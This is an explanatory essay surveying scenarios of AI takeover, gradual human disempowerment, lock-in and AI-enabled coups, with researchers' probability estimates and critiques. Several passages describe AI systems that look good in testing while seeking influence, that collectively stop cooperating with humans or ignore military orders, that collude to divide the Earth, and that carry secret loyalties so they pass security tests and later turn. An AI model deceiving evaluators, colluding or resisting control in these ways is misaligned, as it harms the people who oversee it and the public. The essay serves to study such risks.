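In the second part, some AI systems seek influence for its own sake. Training rewards good performance, and these systems have a strong reason to perform well because people give more work and authority to systems that do. Testing for good character may only reward systems that are good at appearing to have it. Christiano didn't know how common influence-seeking systems would be, but found it very plausible that ordinary training would produce them.

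In one scenario, automated systems behave well as long as people could recover from a revolt. Then a war, natural disaster or serious cyberattack weakens society so much that it could no longer recover. Some systems fail or stop cooperating, which worsens the crisis and gives others the chance to do the same. In another version, nothing is destroyed, but one day generals give an order and the systems don't carry it out.

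On the podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano said that people could not change their minds once they had delegated the world's work to something like 100 billion AI workers. They would have nobody else to do the work, and the AI workers would be strong enough to stop any attempt to go back.

Christiano revised the older story but did not abandon it. He wrote that if takeoff were fast enough, he would expect something closer to the stereotype, with the same two problems arising inside one laboratory. He also said that none of his concerns were new, but he added an account of how people could lose control in a world with widespread AI and years of warning.

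### When nobody is responsible

Most technical work on AI safety was about getting one AI system to do what one person wanted. In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, Critch and Krueger (2020) argued that once someone had a powerful system that followed instructions, others would want a share in controlling it, its makers would want to sell copies, and competitors would try to build their own. Many people would soon be giving instructions to many systems, which would affect one another.

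They called a technology "prepotent" if it meets two conditions. Deploying it would change the Earth at least as much as humanity has so far, and no group of humans could then stop or reverse the change, even if everyone agreed to try. A prepotent technology need not be a superintelligence. Similarly, a virus can destroy a much more intelligent animal by copying itself faster than the immune system can respond.

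A whole economy could therefore be prepotent. In one scenario from Critch and Krueger, automated companies take over industry after industry, including mining and forestry, until they can sustain themselves without human workers or customers, and people have nothing to offer in trade. Critch and Krueger thought such an economy would probably become deadly, because humans need particular air, water, temperatures and food that machines can do without. Since no single developer would have caused this, none would have been responsible for making the economy safe.

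They also described humans becoming mentally and physically weaker as machines did more for them, which would make other disasters more likely. They did not predict that any of this would happen. To show that people can cooperate, they cited the 1987 agreement to ban the chemicals that were damaging the ozone layer, reached only 14 years after scientists discovered the problem. Their example of the danger was the stock market "flash crash" of 2010, which competing trading algorithms helped to cause.

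Critch and Krueger deliberately left out futures in which humans survive but don't flourish, partly to avoid arguing about what counts as a good future. They added many new routes to catastrophe, including multipolar ones, but nearly all of them led to extinction. A multipolar scenario therefore need not have an intermediate outcome, though the two are easily confused.

### The production web

Critch turned the economic scenario into a story in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). The story begins when several technology companies use a new algorithm to sell "management assistant" software. The software recommends more profitable decisions, and managers find it can do almost all of their work, including settling disputes between staff. Companies that use it outcompete the rest, so the others have to adopt it too, and some even replace their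 chief executives with it.

In one scenario, mostly automated companies in construction, materials, property and utilities begin trading with one another. New manufacturers join them, with robots that can build almost anything. Together they form a "production web" that needs nothing from outside. One company develops software that can do engineering, including improving the management software. Within a few years, software and robots have replaced all the human workers at most of these companies, and the workers leave with generous payments.

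Human banks are now too slow for the companies, so they switch to digital currencies, and regulators lose the records they used to check. Because goods are plentiful and very cheap, and competition law judges companies largely by their effect on consumers, it is almost impossible to prove harm in court. Even the companies' own boards can't tell whether the companies are serving people or just keeping them quiet.

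Eventually everyone understands that the companies' aims are incompatible with human survival. By then their sites are everywhere, well defended and essential to daily life. The companies no longer need to please anyone, and they gradually use up or destroy the farmland, drinking water and oxygen that people need, until humanity dies out.

Critch then changed the details. In one version, software replaces engineers before managers. In another, the banks automate themselves and governments demand detailed reports, but countries with looser rules grow rich, and strict countries either relax their rules or lose importance. The ending stays the same because competitive pressure remains whoever takes each step, so fixing one company's AI might achieve little. Critch compared the process to a group of friends walking to a restaurant, who will get there even if one of them wanders off for a moment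 or a different person takes the lead.

Even if each company's AI did what its shareholders wanted, the AIs could together destroy the atmosphere, although the shareholders need air too. Suppose that each of 100 companies earns its owner 10 by polluting, and that each company's pollution does 0.5 worth of harm to every one of the 100 owners. An owner gains a net 9.5 by polluting, whatever the others do. But if all the companies pollute, each owner gains 10 and loses 50.

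Obedient AI alone would not prevent this. But every owner would be better off under a rule that bound them all, and capable AI could help them negotiate and enforce one. For this to happen, governments would have to fail for years while the danger became steadily more obvious, and people would have to give up the important decisions early on. Drexler thought competition gave people little reason to give them up, because strategy depends more on the quality of decisions than on their speed, and an AI that can make an excellent decision can also suggest it to a human executive.

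### Does a slower takeoff lower the risk?

By 2021, writers had described enough different scenarios for a survey of researchers on how likely they thought each one was. Many of the scenarios ended badly even though they assumed slow progress and several powers.

A slow takeoff gives people time to notice failures and fix them, but it may also replace one large danger with a series of smaller ones. Suppose people have a 50% chance of getting through a fast takeoff, and a slow one consists of ten separate crises. If they have a 95% chance of getting through each crisis, their overall chance is 60%. If they have a 90% chance each time, it is 35%. If the first crisis carries a 10% risk and they learn enough to halve the risk after each crisis, their overall chance is 81%.

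Much depends on whether people learn from smaller failures, and *What failure looks like* gives a reason to worry that they won't. If people are good at stopping small failures early, they may never see a medium-sized one, and may not be alarmed enough to prepare for a large one. Having many AI systems can also make learning harder. Christiano pointed out in *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover* that people have a better chance of understanding AI systems when there are fewer of them and more human effort goes into each.

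Partial success is also possible when there are many actors. One country might keep control of its AI while another loses control. People might lose most of their political power but keep enough property to live well. AI systems that could not be sure of winning a war might make and keep a deal with humans. These outcomes are unlikely under a single all-powerful system that has no use for people.

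Rival AI systems might still side with one another against humans. In the fastest version of Critch's story, three automated organisations are covering the planet with factories. To avoid conflict, they agree, without human involvement, to divide the Earth and the space above it into three sectors. The systems in Christiano's story don't need an agreement, because they all have the same reason to stop cooperating with humans at the same moment. Drexler, however, thought that collusion among AI systems would be fragile and easy to disrupt.

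A takeoff that starts slowly can still end with one winner. If AI capability doubles every year, a project with a six-month lead is 1.4 times as capable as its nearest rival. If the doubling time later shrinks to a month, the same lead makes it 64 times as capable, unless its rivals catch up by copying, buying or stealing what it has.

### Christiano's probabilities

Christiano's April 2023 estimates take all these possibilities into account. The first four rows of the table, which is based on *Graphical Representations of Paul Christiano's Doom Model*, make up his 46% chance that humanity irreversibly messes up its future within ten years of powerful AI.

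| Outcome | Probability | Are most people still alive? |
|---|---|---|
| AI takeover that kills most people | 11% | No |
| AI takeover that leaves most people alive | 11% | Yes |
| Most people die for another reason, such as a more destructive war | 9% | No |
| The future is ruined in some other way | 15% | Yes |
| None of these within ten years | 54% | Yes |

In 57% of the futures that Christiano considered ruined, most people are still alive. "Most" means only more than half, so these futures could still include billions of deaths. The 15% covers outcomes such as humanity driving itself crazy, creating a permanent dystopia or making unwise commitments it can't take back.

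Christiano thought the world was reasonably robust against extinction but much less so against losing control. He saw nothing outside the process that would correct it. His figures assume that people try to prevent a takeover. Without that effort, he would have put the chance that human-built AI systems take over at about 50% instead of 15%.

The last row of the table covers every future that is not irreversibly ruined after ten years, from near-utopia to a world with most of today's troubles. Christiano did not divide it further. He also warned that his answers changed from day to day and should be read as having about half a significant figure. The division between death and survival is a rough judgement about what an AI would do after taking over.

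### How many people would a takeover kill?

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, estimated in *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025) that a takeover by misaligned AI would kill about half of the people alive, averaged over the possible outcomes, and would have about a 25% chance of causing human extinction. He described the notes as low-effort and the subject as very speculative. He also counted as deaths cases where an AI changed people beyond recognition, or turned them into computer copies, in ways that they would not accept even on reflection.

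Greenblatt's main argument is that keeping people alive would take an AI little time and few resources. An AI with complete power would probably expand its industry until it had boiled the oceans or taken the Earth apart, which would kill everyone unless the AI had some reason to spare them. But moving people into shelters would probably delay the expansion by less than a month and use less than a billionth of the resources the AI could eventually reach. A very slight concern for humans might therefore be enough for the AI to spare them. That concern could come from the AI's own preferences, or from a hope that others, such as aliens it meets later, would reward it for having spared people.

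He thought it about 85% likely that an AI would have such a motive, and about 20% likely that a slight motive would not be enough. That gives a roughly 70% chance (0.85 × 0.8 = 68%) that people survive the expansion because of it. After allowing for AIs that care much more, or that don't want to expand quickly, he put the chance of extinction through industrial expansion at 15%. He added 4% for an AI that wants to kill people and about 5% for deaths during the takeover itself, bringing it to roughly 25%. In the remaining 75% of cases, he expected about 35% of people to die. The total is 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.35 = 0.51, or about half.

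Readers disputed nearly every step of the argument. In the discussion under *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, one argued that caring slightly about something does not mean spending a small share of one's resources on it. Someone who values peaches at $5 and apples at 5 cents just buys peaches, rather than buying apples 1% of the time. A billionth of the reachable universe may still be a whole galaxy, and an AI might always have a better use for it. Greenblatt replied that he meant a different kind of caring, the kind that would stop most people from wiping out a planet of aliens for extra territory, however much they could do with it.

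That reply relies on AI being like humans in this respect. Several commenters thought that training was very unlikely to produce respect for the wishes of weaker beings by accident, and that developers who could produce it deliberately would already have solved most of the alignment problem. Greenblatt thought that ordinary commercial training was reasonably likely to produce a little of it. This is probably the most important disagreement in the discussion, because if the AI has no wish to spare people, it doesn't matter that doing so would take few resources.

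Others thought that most of the killing would happen earlier. *But why would the AI kill us?* suggests that an AI would not leave "clever antagonists" behind it, because they might build a rival. Greenblatt pointed out that human coups often kill surprisingly few people, and that if an AI was steadily gaining power, killing people might only provoke resistance. Critics replied that coup leaders want a population to rule and other countries to trade with, while an AI might want neither.

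Competition between AIs makes human survival less likely. AIs in an all-out industrial race might be unable to accept even a short delay. One commenter argued that an AI with rivals has a reason to strike before they do, even if its plan is riskier and kills more people. Greenblatt agreed that having many rogue AIs in different situations makes it more likely that at least one would benefit from mass killing. After writing the notes, he raised his estimate of the chance that industrial expansion kills most people to perhaps 35%.

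Christiano's figures imply a 50% chance that a takeover kills most people, while Greenblatt's 50% is the average share of people a takeover would kill. Greenblatt put the chance of extinction after a takeover at 25%. Combining that with Christiano's 22% chance of takeover would give a 5.5% chance of extinction by this route and a 16.5% chance of a takeover with at least some survivors. Greenblatt doubted that differences of this size should change what people work on, because the survivors would still have lost control of the future.

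## How could people lose influence without an AI takeover?

People could lose influence without a takeover if the economy, the state and culture no longer depended on them. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue that these systems have served people fairly well because they depended on people's work, taxes and cooperation. AI that does the same things better and more cheaply would end that dependence. This could happen if companies, officials and ordinary users keep choosing whatever works best for them at the time, even if no AI deceives anyone or seizes power.

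Christiano's "What failure looks like" and Critch's production web scenario had already described parts of this process. Kulveit and colleagues extended the account to culture and the state, and tried to explain why institutions serve people at all.

### Why institutions serve people

Kulveit and colleagues apply the word "alignment" to societies as well as machines. In their sense, an economy or a government is aligned to the extent that it gives people what they want. They think today's institutions are fairly well aligned, but they don't claim that these institutions are just.

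Part of this alignment comes from deliberate acts such as voting, striking and boycotting. The rest comes from institutions' dependence on people. A state that needs skilled workers has a reason to build schools, and a company that needs customers has a reason to make things they like. Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence matters more than people realise, because nobody has ever seen a large society without it. Even the cruellest governments have needed people to work for them, and have tended to collapse when they could not meet people's basic needs.

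### The economy

In the United States, pay for labour has stayed at around 60% of GDP for over a century, and consumer spending is about 70%. Most people earn money by making things for other people, then spend it on things that other people make. If AI does most of the work, wages would no longer fund most consumer spending, and companies would have less reason to produce what ordinary people want.

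Besides the competition that drives Critch's production web, other pressures push companies to use AI instead of human workers. Training a human expert takes years, while copying an AI system takes only computing power. Employers also have to follow rules on minimum pay, safety and social insurance for human staff but not for machines. People may also stop training for jobs they expect AI to take, which leaves employers with fewer skilled workers and more reason to use AI.

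Wages could rise for years before falling. In a simple model that Kulveit and colleagues include, wages grow early in automation and then collapse before AI can do every task. While many tasks still require people, cheap AI makes human work on those tasks more valuable. Once only a few such tasks are left, so many workers compete for them that wages fall.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people stay rich by today's standards, perhaps through shares or state benefits, but control a shrinking part of the economy. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to get what they need. AI-run businesses might outbid them for land and energy, making food hard to afford even when entertainment is nearly free.

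### The state

States have needed people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. A government can't antagonise its army too much, because soldiers may refuse orders or join a coup. Automated weapons and surveillance would remove that limit, and might also let a government stop a protest before it began. Kulveit and colleagues note that South Korea and Taiwan became democracies about two generations after autocratic governments invested in education and the rule of law. A government that didn't need educated workers would have less reason to invest in either.

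People could lose influence even if elections continued. Politicians might ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and what existing law means. If the laws became too complicated for anyone to understand without AI, citizens would find it hard to criticise them or challenge them in court. Governments would accept this partly because AI administration is cheaper and more consistent, and partly because they fear falling behind other countries.

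### Culture

Kulveit and colleagues treat culture as a kind of evolution, in which songs, customs and beliefs compete to spread. Until now, these have needed human minds to spread, so a belief that destroyed its followers tended to disappear with them. AI systems can also write, recommend and pass on ideas, so an ideology that was terrible for people could survive without many human followers.

AI could also speed up the competition. A system that tests huge numbers of messages can find the most addictive or persuasive ones faster than people can learn to resist them. AI companions offer patience and affection that many people can't easily get from others, so those people have a good reason to spend more time with machines. People might produce more art than ever and still lose influence. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to Indigenous cultures in North America, some of which are flourishing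 artistically but have little influence over the states around them.

Their early example is "Sydney", a moody and sometimes hostile personality that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about it, and these texts became part of the training data for later models. Other companies' models could then imitate Sydney after a few lines of prompting. The example shows an idea spreading partly through machines, but it did little harm, and developers noticed the problem and now usually adjust their products to prevent it.

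### Can one system protect people from another?

Kulveit and colleagues argue that voters and governments might not step in if AI weakened people's economic position, because economic power can also turn public attitudes and government policy against people. For decades, the tobacco industry used its money to shape both. Companies that profit from replacing workers would have similar reasons to lobby for it, and more money to do so as they grew.

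Relying on one system to correct another also puts more strain on the system doing the correcting. For example, a state's revenue could move from wages to AI profits. Suppose a hypothetical country taxes all income at 30%, and AI raises total income from 100 to 200 while wages fall by two thirds.

| | Before AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|
| Wages | 60 | 20 |
| Profits | 40 | 180 |
| Tax revenue | 30 | 60 |
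| Share of revenue from wages | 60% | 10% |
| Revenue lost if workers withhold half their labour | 30% | 5% |
| Extra revenue from training that raises wages by 10% | 1.8 | 0.6 |
| Extra revenue from power plants that raise profits by 5% | 0.6 | 2.7 |

The government is twice as rich, so it has no fiscal reason to resist the change. But a strike that would once have cost it 30% of its revenue now costs 5%. These figures count only the tax on wages, and before AI a strike would have hurt profits as well. If the training and the power plants each cost 1, a finance minister who cares only about the budget would have paid for the training before the change, but would pay for the power plants after it.

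Suppose the government spends half of its 60 on benefits. Workers used to keep 42 after tax. They now keep 14 in wages and receive 30 in benefits, so they have slightly more money than before, and the government has as much left for other spending as it used to. But about two thirds of workers' income now depends on a decision by the state, which has, in the words of Kulveit and colleagues, "gained economic leverage over humans".

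Existing taxes may speed up the change. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that employers owe payroll tax only on what they pay people, so they can lower their tax bill by replacing staff with AI. Payroll taxes usually fund programmes such as pensions and health care, which would lose revenue just as more people needed them.

The profits may also end up abroad. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) models a country such as the United Kingdom that imports much of its AI, and examines which taxes could still capture the income. If the government in the example could not tax half the profits, its revenue would be 33 instead of 60. Paying the same benefits would leave only 3 for everything else.

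The example leaves out votes, which a government may still need even if it no longer needs workers' taxes. Pensioners pay little tax on wages, but many democracies treat them generously, partly because they vote in large numbers. The example therefore shows people losing one kind of leverage. They would lose the rest only if elections also stopped giving them control.

### What oil states show

Kulveit and colleagues support their argument with the example of rentier states, which get most of their income from a resource such as oil. Their governments need less from citizens and can buy the loyalty of elites and the army. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) uses the same comparison to argue that governments should tax AI before they lose the incentive to look after people.

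That paper overstates its case when it says most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in "abject poverty". Many Saudi and Omani citizens have long had free health care, subsidised fuel and government jobs, but little say in politics. This is closer to relative disempowerment than to destitution. Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil, and it remained one. Oil income therefore doesn't determine how a state treats its people, and much may depend on how strong its institutions are when the money arrives. But even an oil state needs people as soldiers, police and officials, so AI could make a government less dependent on its people than oil does.

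Drago and Laine (2025) centred their argument in *The Intelligence Curse* on this comparison. They expect companies and states that earn their money from AI to stop investing in people, as some oil states do. The process begins with what they call "pyramid replacement", in which companies stop hiring for entry-level jobs and then automate higher and higher levels. An earlier essay that became part of the series, *By Default Capital Will Matter More Than Ever After AGI*, focuses less on inequality between people than on the risk that society will have fewer reasons to care about people at all, and that those who already hold power will be harder to replace.

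In this account, powerful people and organisations neglect everyone else because they benefit from it. Kulveit and colleagues think that even powerful people might eventually lose control, as they come to depend on systems they can't understand or overrule. As a remedy, Drago and Laine want developers to build AI that helps people do their work, and eventually to give everyone AI under their own control. Kulveit and colleagues include AI representatives among their proposals, but doubt that aligning individual systems with their designers' intentions would be enough.

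Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, reached a related conclusion from economics in the same month as Kulveit and colleagues. He describes a "tail risk", an unlikely but very bad outcome in which human-level AI concentrates the world economy and breaks democratic institutions, but he also thinks AI might create abundance and unprecedented freedom.

### Slow damage and sudden collapse

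A year before Kulveit and colleagues published their paper, the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguished decisive from accumulative existential risk in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024). A decisive risk is an abrupt catastrophe, such as a superintelligence seizing control. An accumulative risk builds up from many smaller harms, which weaken society until a shock causes an irreversible collapse.

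Her main scenario combines manipulation by AI assistants, threats to digital and biological security, surveillance, loss of trust, economic disruption and violations of rights. None of these needs to threaten humanity by itself. For example, a cyberattack on banks might do lasting damage only because people no longer trusted the government or the news, and so couldn't agree on what had happened or how to respond.

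Gradual disempowerment does not require a shock or collapse. GDP could grow quickly, crime could fall and public services could improve while people lost the ability to change course. This makes it harder to notice than the harms in Kasirzadeh's scenario, many of which people would complain about as they happened.

### An existential catastrophe by a slower route

Kulveit and colleagues consider the end of this process an existential catastrophe, so gradual disempowerment is an intermediate scenario mainly because of how it happens. They argue that people who no longer control resources may eventually be unable to keep themselves alive, and that extinction is a plausible result. Even if life stayed as comfortable as it is now, they would consider permanently losing control of the economy an enormous loss of potential.

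Kulveit and colleagues give no probability of their own, but they quote an estimate by Critch. He put a further 50% on humanity gradually giving up control of the Earth to AI and dying out as a result. Of that, 40 percentage points were for a process between 2030 and 2040, with the last people dying in the 2040s. The estimate is a personal judgement about a much deadlier version of the process than the relative disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues also describe.

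80,000 Hours, which advises people on careers with a large social impact, points out in *Gradual disempowerment* that some versions of losing control to AI could look like utopia, with people flourishing under benevolent AI management. People might also decide to leave the future to AI systems that they regard as worthy descendants. 80,000 Hours worries more about an accidental handover that few people would endorse, for example to machines with no conscious experience.

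### Would aligned AI solve the problem?

AI systems that were wiser than any human adviser and faithfully served people's interests could warn them about losing influence and help them prevent it. Some alignment researchers therefore told Kulveit that gradual disempowerment needed little attention now. They argued that aligned AI would solve the problem later, and that without aligned AI humanity would be doomed anyway.

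Kulveit replies in *Gradual Disempowerment Shell Games and Flinches* that a superhuman AI is unlikely to run in one person's garage and faithfully represent that person. A large company or a government will probably build it, after years in which weaker AI has already changed what companies and governments want. An AI that faithfully serves a ministry might help it ignore citizens.

This is a good answer to people who assume the problem will solve itself, but a weaker one against a plan to give everyone a capable AI representative, which Kulveit and colleagues themselves suggest. How well that plan works depends on whether ordinary people's AI is nearly as good as what companies and governments use, and on whether those institutions have to listen to it.

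Good advice also wouldn't remove competitive pressure. A company that kept people in charge might go bankrupt if its competitors didn't, and an agreement between companies to do so would be harder to enforce the more profitable it was to break.

### Could people keep control through ownership and votes?

People who lost their jobs could still own companies and vote. If people owned all the AI systems, they would also own the profits, and AI advisers could invest each person's savings as skilfully as anyone else's.

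Kulveit and colleagues cite an argument by Beren Millidge that owning capital doesn't guarantee lasting power when technology changes quickly. For example, the English landed aristocracy was in a very strong position when the industrial revolution began, but lost power to entrepreneurs. Suppose people's investments are worth 90 and grow by 5% a year, while AI companies they can't invest in are worth 10 and grow by 20%. After 20 years, people's wealth is about 2.7 times what it was, but their share of the total has fallen from 90% to 38%.

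However, somebody owns the other 62%. If the owners are a few human shareholders, most people may have lost control to them, but humanity has not lost control to AI. People as a whole would lose influence this way only if AI systems owned the companies or made decisions that the owners couldn't overrule. The aristocrats lost power to other people, so their example doesn't show that humanity will lose power to AI.

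Legal power can become ceremonial. British tax officials still collect money in the king's name, though the king doesn't decide how the government spends it. But the change involved open conflict. Parliament's side fought and executed Charles I, and a later revolution drove out James II. If owners and voters resist as the kings did, AI systems would need to defeat them, which would be closer to an ordinary takeover than to a slow loss of influence.

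Property and votes also depend on institutions that enforce them. Kulveit complains in *Shell Games and Flinches* that people answer worries about the economy by pointing to the state, worries about the state by pointing to culture, and worries about culture by pointing back to the economy or the state. Each answer is reasonable if the other systems still work, but AI could weaken all three at once. Kulveit is right that they may fail together, but they also start out reasonably well aligned with human interests and could help keep one another that way. Kulveit doesn't show which effect would be stronger.

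### Is AI different from earlier technology?

New technology has raised living standards for centuries, often despite predictions that it would leave workers with nothing to do. Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI could be different because earlier machines either made people more productive or took over narrow tasks. A person using a calculator still has to know which sum to do and why, but AI may eventually work that out as well as do the arithmetic.

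The distinction is reasonable, but it depends on how complete automation becomes. If customers still want human teachers, nurses and performers, those workers keep some income and bargaining power. In the simple model of automation, wages also rise before they collapse. Someone who expects AI to follow the pattern of earlier technology and someone who expects gradual disempowerment could therefore both predict good wages for the next few years, so rising wages wouldn't show which of them is right.

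### Does the argument depend on misaligned AI?

Critics also argue that gradual disempowerment amounts to a more familiar danger. If the AI systems in companies and ministries do what the people in charge want, those people keep their power. If the systems act against everyone's wishes, they are misaligned, which researchers were already trying to prevent.

People could also lose control even if every AI system obeys its owner, because competition between the owners could produce a result that none of them wants, as with the 100 polluting companies in the earlier example. A president may already have little control over a large bureaucracy, and AI systems that serve the bureaucracy's interests could reduce that control further.

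The objection still makes the bad ending harder to explain. The leaders of states and companies would have strong reasons to keep control and excellent advice on how to keep it. To lose it, they would have to fail to cooperate for years, or accept short-term gains knowing that they would lose power later as a result. Kulveit and colleagues give reasons to expect such failures, but they don't show that the failures would continue until recovery was impossible. The early part of their argument, that ordinary people would lose bargaining power, needs much weaker assumptions than the conclusion that all of humanity would lose control.

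Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, addresses the same weakness from sociology. He argues that Kulveit et al. and Kasirzadeh include feedback that increases the danger but omit feedback that would limit it. People interpret what is happening to them, form movements and fight over new technology, sometimes before it arrives. It would be unusual for a society to move towards catastrophe without serious opposition.

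Kulveit and colleagues expect governments with advanced surveillance to suppress resistance, and countries that limit AI to fall behind those that don't. But Jedlička is right that they say more about how resistance might fail than about how it might succeed. His criticism is not very reassuring, because he thinks the anticipation of powerful AI could itself cause major social conflict. His argument makes a smooth decline seem less likely, and reversals, sudden breaks and differences between countries more likely.

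### What researchers have measured

So far, researchers have produced better ways to describe a loss of influence than evidence of how much people have lost. In *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, a report for the research institute RAND, Moon and Boudreaux (2026) model decisions in terms of decisive coalitions, which are groups that can settle a question whatever everyone else wants. A decisive coalition is minimal if losing any one member would stop it from being decisive.

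Suppose a council of five people decides by majority, so a proposal needs three votes to pass. If the council gives votes to four AI systems, a proposal needs five votes out of nine. The people can then pass a proposal without AI support only if all five agree, while the four AI systems, voting together, need only one person's vote.

Moon and Boudreaux propose tracking how decisive coalitions are distributed, how small they can be, and who belongs to them. People can lose influence because fewer of them take part, AI systems gain decision-making power, or AI systems choose which options people see. Their model ends with a single minimal coalition that decides everything. A human dictator would also fit that description, so researchers would have to check who belongs to the coalition before blaming AI.

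The model shows what to measure, but it does not estimate how far any real society has moved. It could also be difficult to apply, because an official who approves every AI recommendation without reading it still formally has a decisive vote.

Evidence from workplaces is more concrete but much narrower. EconoTimes' *Researchers Warn AI Delegation Could Erode Human Influence* (2026) describes an April 2026 report by an MIT working group that studied more than 20 companies in four groups of industries. In the AI applications it examined, workers spent more time supervising automated systems and less operating processes by hand. The working group found no consistent change in the skills workers needed. These findings don't show whether the workers have less bargaining power, or whether they could overrule the systems they supervise.

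Human supervision is one of the usual remedies for loss of influence. But in an August 2026 paper, also reported by EconoTimes, Margaret Mitchell, Avijit Ghosh and Samir Passi argue that people may pay less attention when they have to approve an AI agent's actions repeatedly, and that long periods of automation may erode the skills they need to supervise it. Their argument doesn't establish how often oversight fails.

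Kulveit and colleagues suggest wider indicators, including AI's share of GDP, the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI makes and the proportion of popular content that people create. The website *Tracking AI Influence* collects such indicators. Even accurate figures would need careful interpretation. If AI writes half of all news articles but editors choose the subjects and check the results, people may have lost little control. They may have lost a lot if an AI system decides which articles anyone sees, even if people write them all.

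### How the idea spread

Kulveit and colleagues released their paper in January 2025. *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* praised it under the heading "We Finally Have a Good Paper". It called the problem a major one even if humanity survived faster dangers, and acknowledged that it had no good solution to offer. But in *Shell Games and Flinches* the following month, Kulveit described conversations in which clever people understood the argument and then changed the subject to more familiar risks. He guessed that fewer than ten economists were taking the argument seriously.

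One commenter there, who worked on technical alignment, admitted he felt an urge to dismiss such concerns because they gave him no obvious work to do. He still thought it made sense for him to continue with alignment, where he had many ideas, but he wanted others to consider working on gradual disempowerment.

In July 2025, Kulveit and colleagues (2025) presented a version at ICML, a major machine learning conference. They had retitled it *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, putting the claim about existential risk first. Position papers argue for a view, so its acceptance showed that reviewers found the argument worth discussing, not that they thought the outcome likely.

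80,000 Hours later added gradual disempowerment to its profiles of pressing problems as an "exploratory" entry. It says it is very uncertain how likely the various scenarios are and which measures would help. It mainly recommends more research, and suggests that people with backgrounds in history, economics, sociology and political science might be especially useful.

CBS News brought gradual disempowerment to a national audience on 19 October 2026 with *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of* (2026), and wrote in the headline that this scenario "may be the hardest to stop". Jay Chooi, who runs a company that evaluates robots in the workplace, told CBS that gradual disempowerment was at "the very top" of his list. The next day, Landymore (2026) retold the story for the technology site Futurism in *Experts Warn of Humans Becoming Empty Vessels Controlled by AI*.

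Landymore's examples include students who use ChatGPT for homework and hikers who got stranded on a mountain after following an AI's plan. These people relied too much on a tool, which is easier to picture than a government that no longer needs its taxpayers. But in the original argument, even people who think for themselves and use AI sensibly could lose influence if employers, governments and cultural institutions no longer needed them.

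## Could a mediocre or oppressive future become permanent?

People who have lost influence over their governments have often won it back, sometimes after several generations. If they always can, dictatorship and gradual disempowerment are temporary, and a forecaster who cares mainly about the very long run can still divide nearly all the probability between extinction and a near-best future. But if lock-in can make dictatorship or disempowerment permanent, a disappointing world could be the final outcome, and the forecaster would have to assign it some of the probability too.

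Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman made the best-known technical case that a mediocre or oppressive future could become permanent in *AGI and Lock-in* (2022). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do roughly any intellectual work a person can. They call a feature of the world locked in after a certain moment if its long-run future was very uncertain before then and far fewer outcomes are likely afterwards.

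Under this definition, a locked-in world can still change a great deal. It could alternate between boom and bust forever. It could also have rulers who are free to alter it but almost certainly never will, which Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) treats as one of the central cases.

### Storing values and enforcing them

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman imagine that most of the world's economic and military powers set up an institution and give it the means to defend itself. They argue that the institution could use AGI to pursue its agenda for at least millions of years, and perhaps trillions. This claim is about what the technology would allow, and gives little indication of whether anyone would do it.

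The first step is to store the institution's values without loss. Founders die, and their successors reinterpret what they wrote. An AI system that understands the founders' aims can be copied exactly, and its keepers can compare the copies and repair any that have changed. If they keep nine copies in different places, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of being destroyed in any year, and replace losses at the end of the year, the chance of losing all nine in the same year is 1 in 10²⁷. Over a trillion years, the chance of this happening is still about 1 in 10¹⁵.

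That calculation assumes the losses are independent. If a shared design flaw or an act of sabotage has a one-in-a-million chance each year of destroying all nine copies together, the chance of this happening within a million years is 63%. A single cause that affects every copy is therefore a much greater threat to such an institution than ordinary decay.

Enforcement comes next in Forethought's retelling, when a dominant power writes a constitution and trains an AGI to uphold it. The AGI might run the country itself, or every police and military machine might obey the constitution and consult the AGI when its meaning is unclear. These machines would also stop anyone from building disloyal ones. Their aims could drift as they keep learning, so the institution periodically reloads the original AGI to check them. Forethought compares this to calling up the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to ask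 what they meant by the US Constitution.

Each part of the plan depends on an assumption that could fail.

| Assumption | What would break it |
|---|---|
| Developers can give an AGI the goal they intend | The AGI pursues something slightly different |
| The backups never all fail together | A shared flaw, or sabotage by someone who can reach them all |
| The AGI can keep learning without changing its aims | New evidence, or a case its founders never imagined |
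| The enforcers notice every serious challenge | Somebody builds a powerful rival AI in secret |
| No outsider can overthrow the institution | Another state, or an alien civilisation, with similar technology |
| The people in charge want permanence | They give up power or let others revise the rules |

Even if the first assumption fails, an AGI with the wrong goal could use the same backups and enforcers to make its own preferences permanent.

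### Seizing power without followers

Soldiers and officials can stop a coup by refusing to take part. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that advanced AI could remove this obstacle and let a very small group, or even one person, seize power in an established democracy.

The most direct route to permanent oppression is for a head of state or a military commander to replace people with AI systems that are loyal only to that leader. A human officer may refuse to fire on a crowd because it would violate the constitution, but a machine that follows the chain of command will fire unless its designers have trained it to refuse illegal orders.

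The loyalty could also be secret. The head of an AI company might train systems that appear to serve their customers but serve the company's head. Military robots could pass every security test and turn against the government only once the army had come to rely on them. If AI systems did most of the work of building later systems, they could train the same loyalty into them.

Someone, such as an official or executive, could also gain exclusive access to much better AI than everyone else has, and use its superhuman help in strategy, persuasion, hacking and weapons design to build up power until a coup was easy. This advantage would matter most during a fast takeoff.

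In all these cases the AI does what somebody wants, so solving alignment would not remove the danger of a human takeover. Better alignment might even help the plotters, who need systems they can trust. In a 2026 poll, AI safety leaders ranked this danger as under-resourced.

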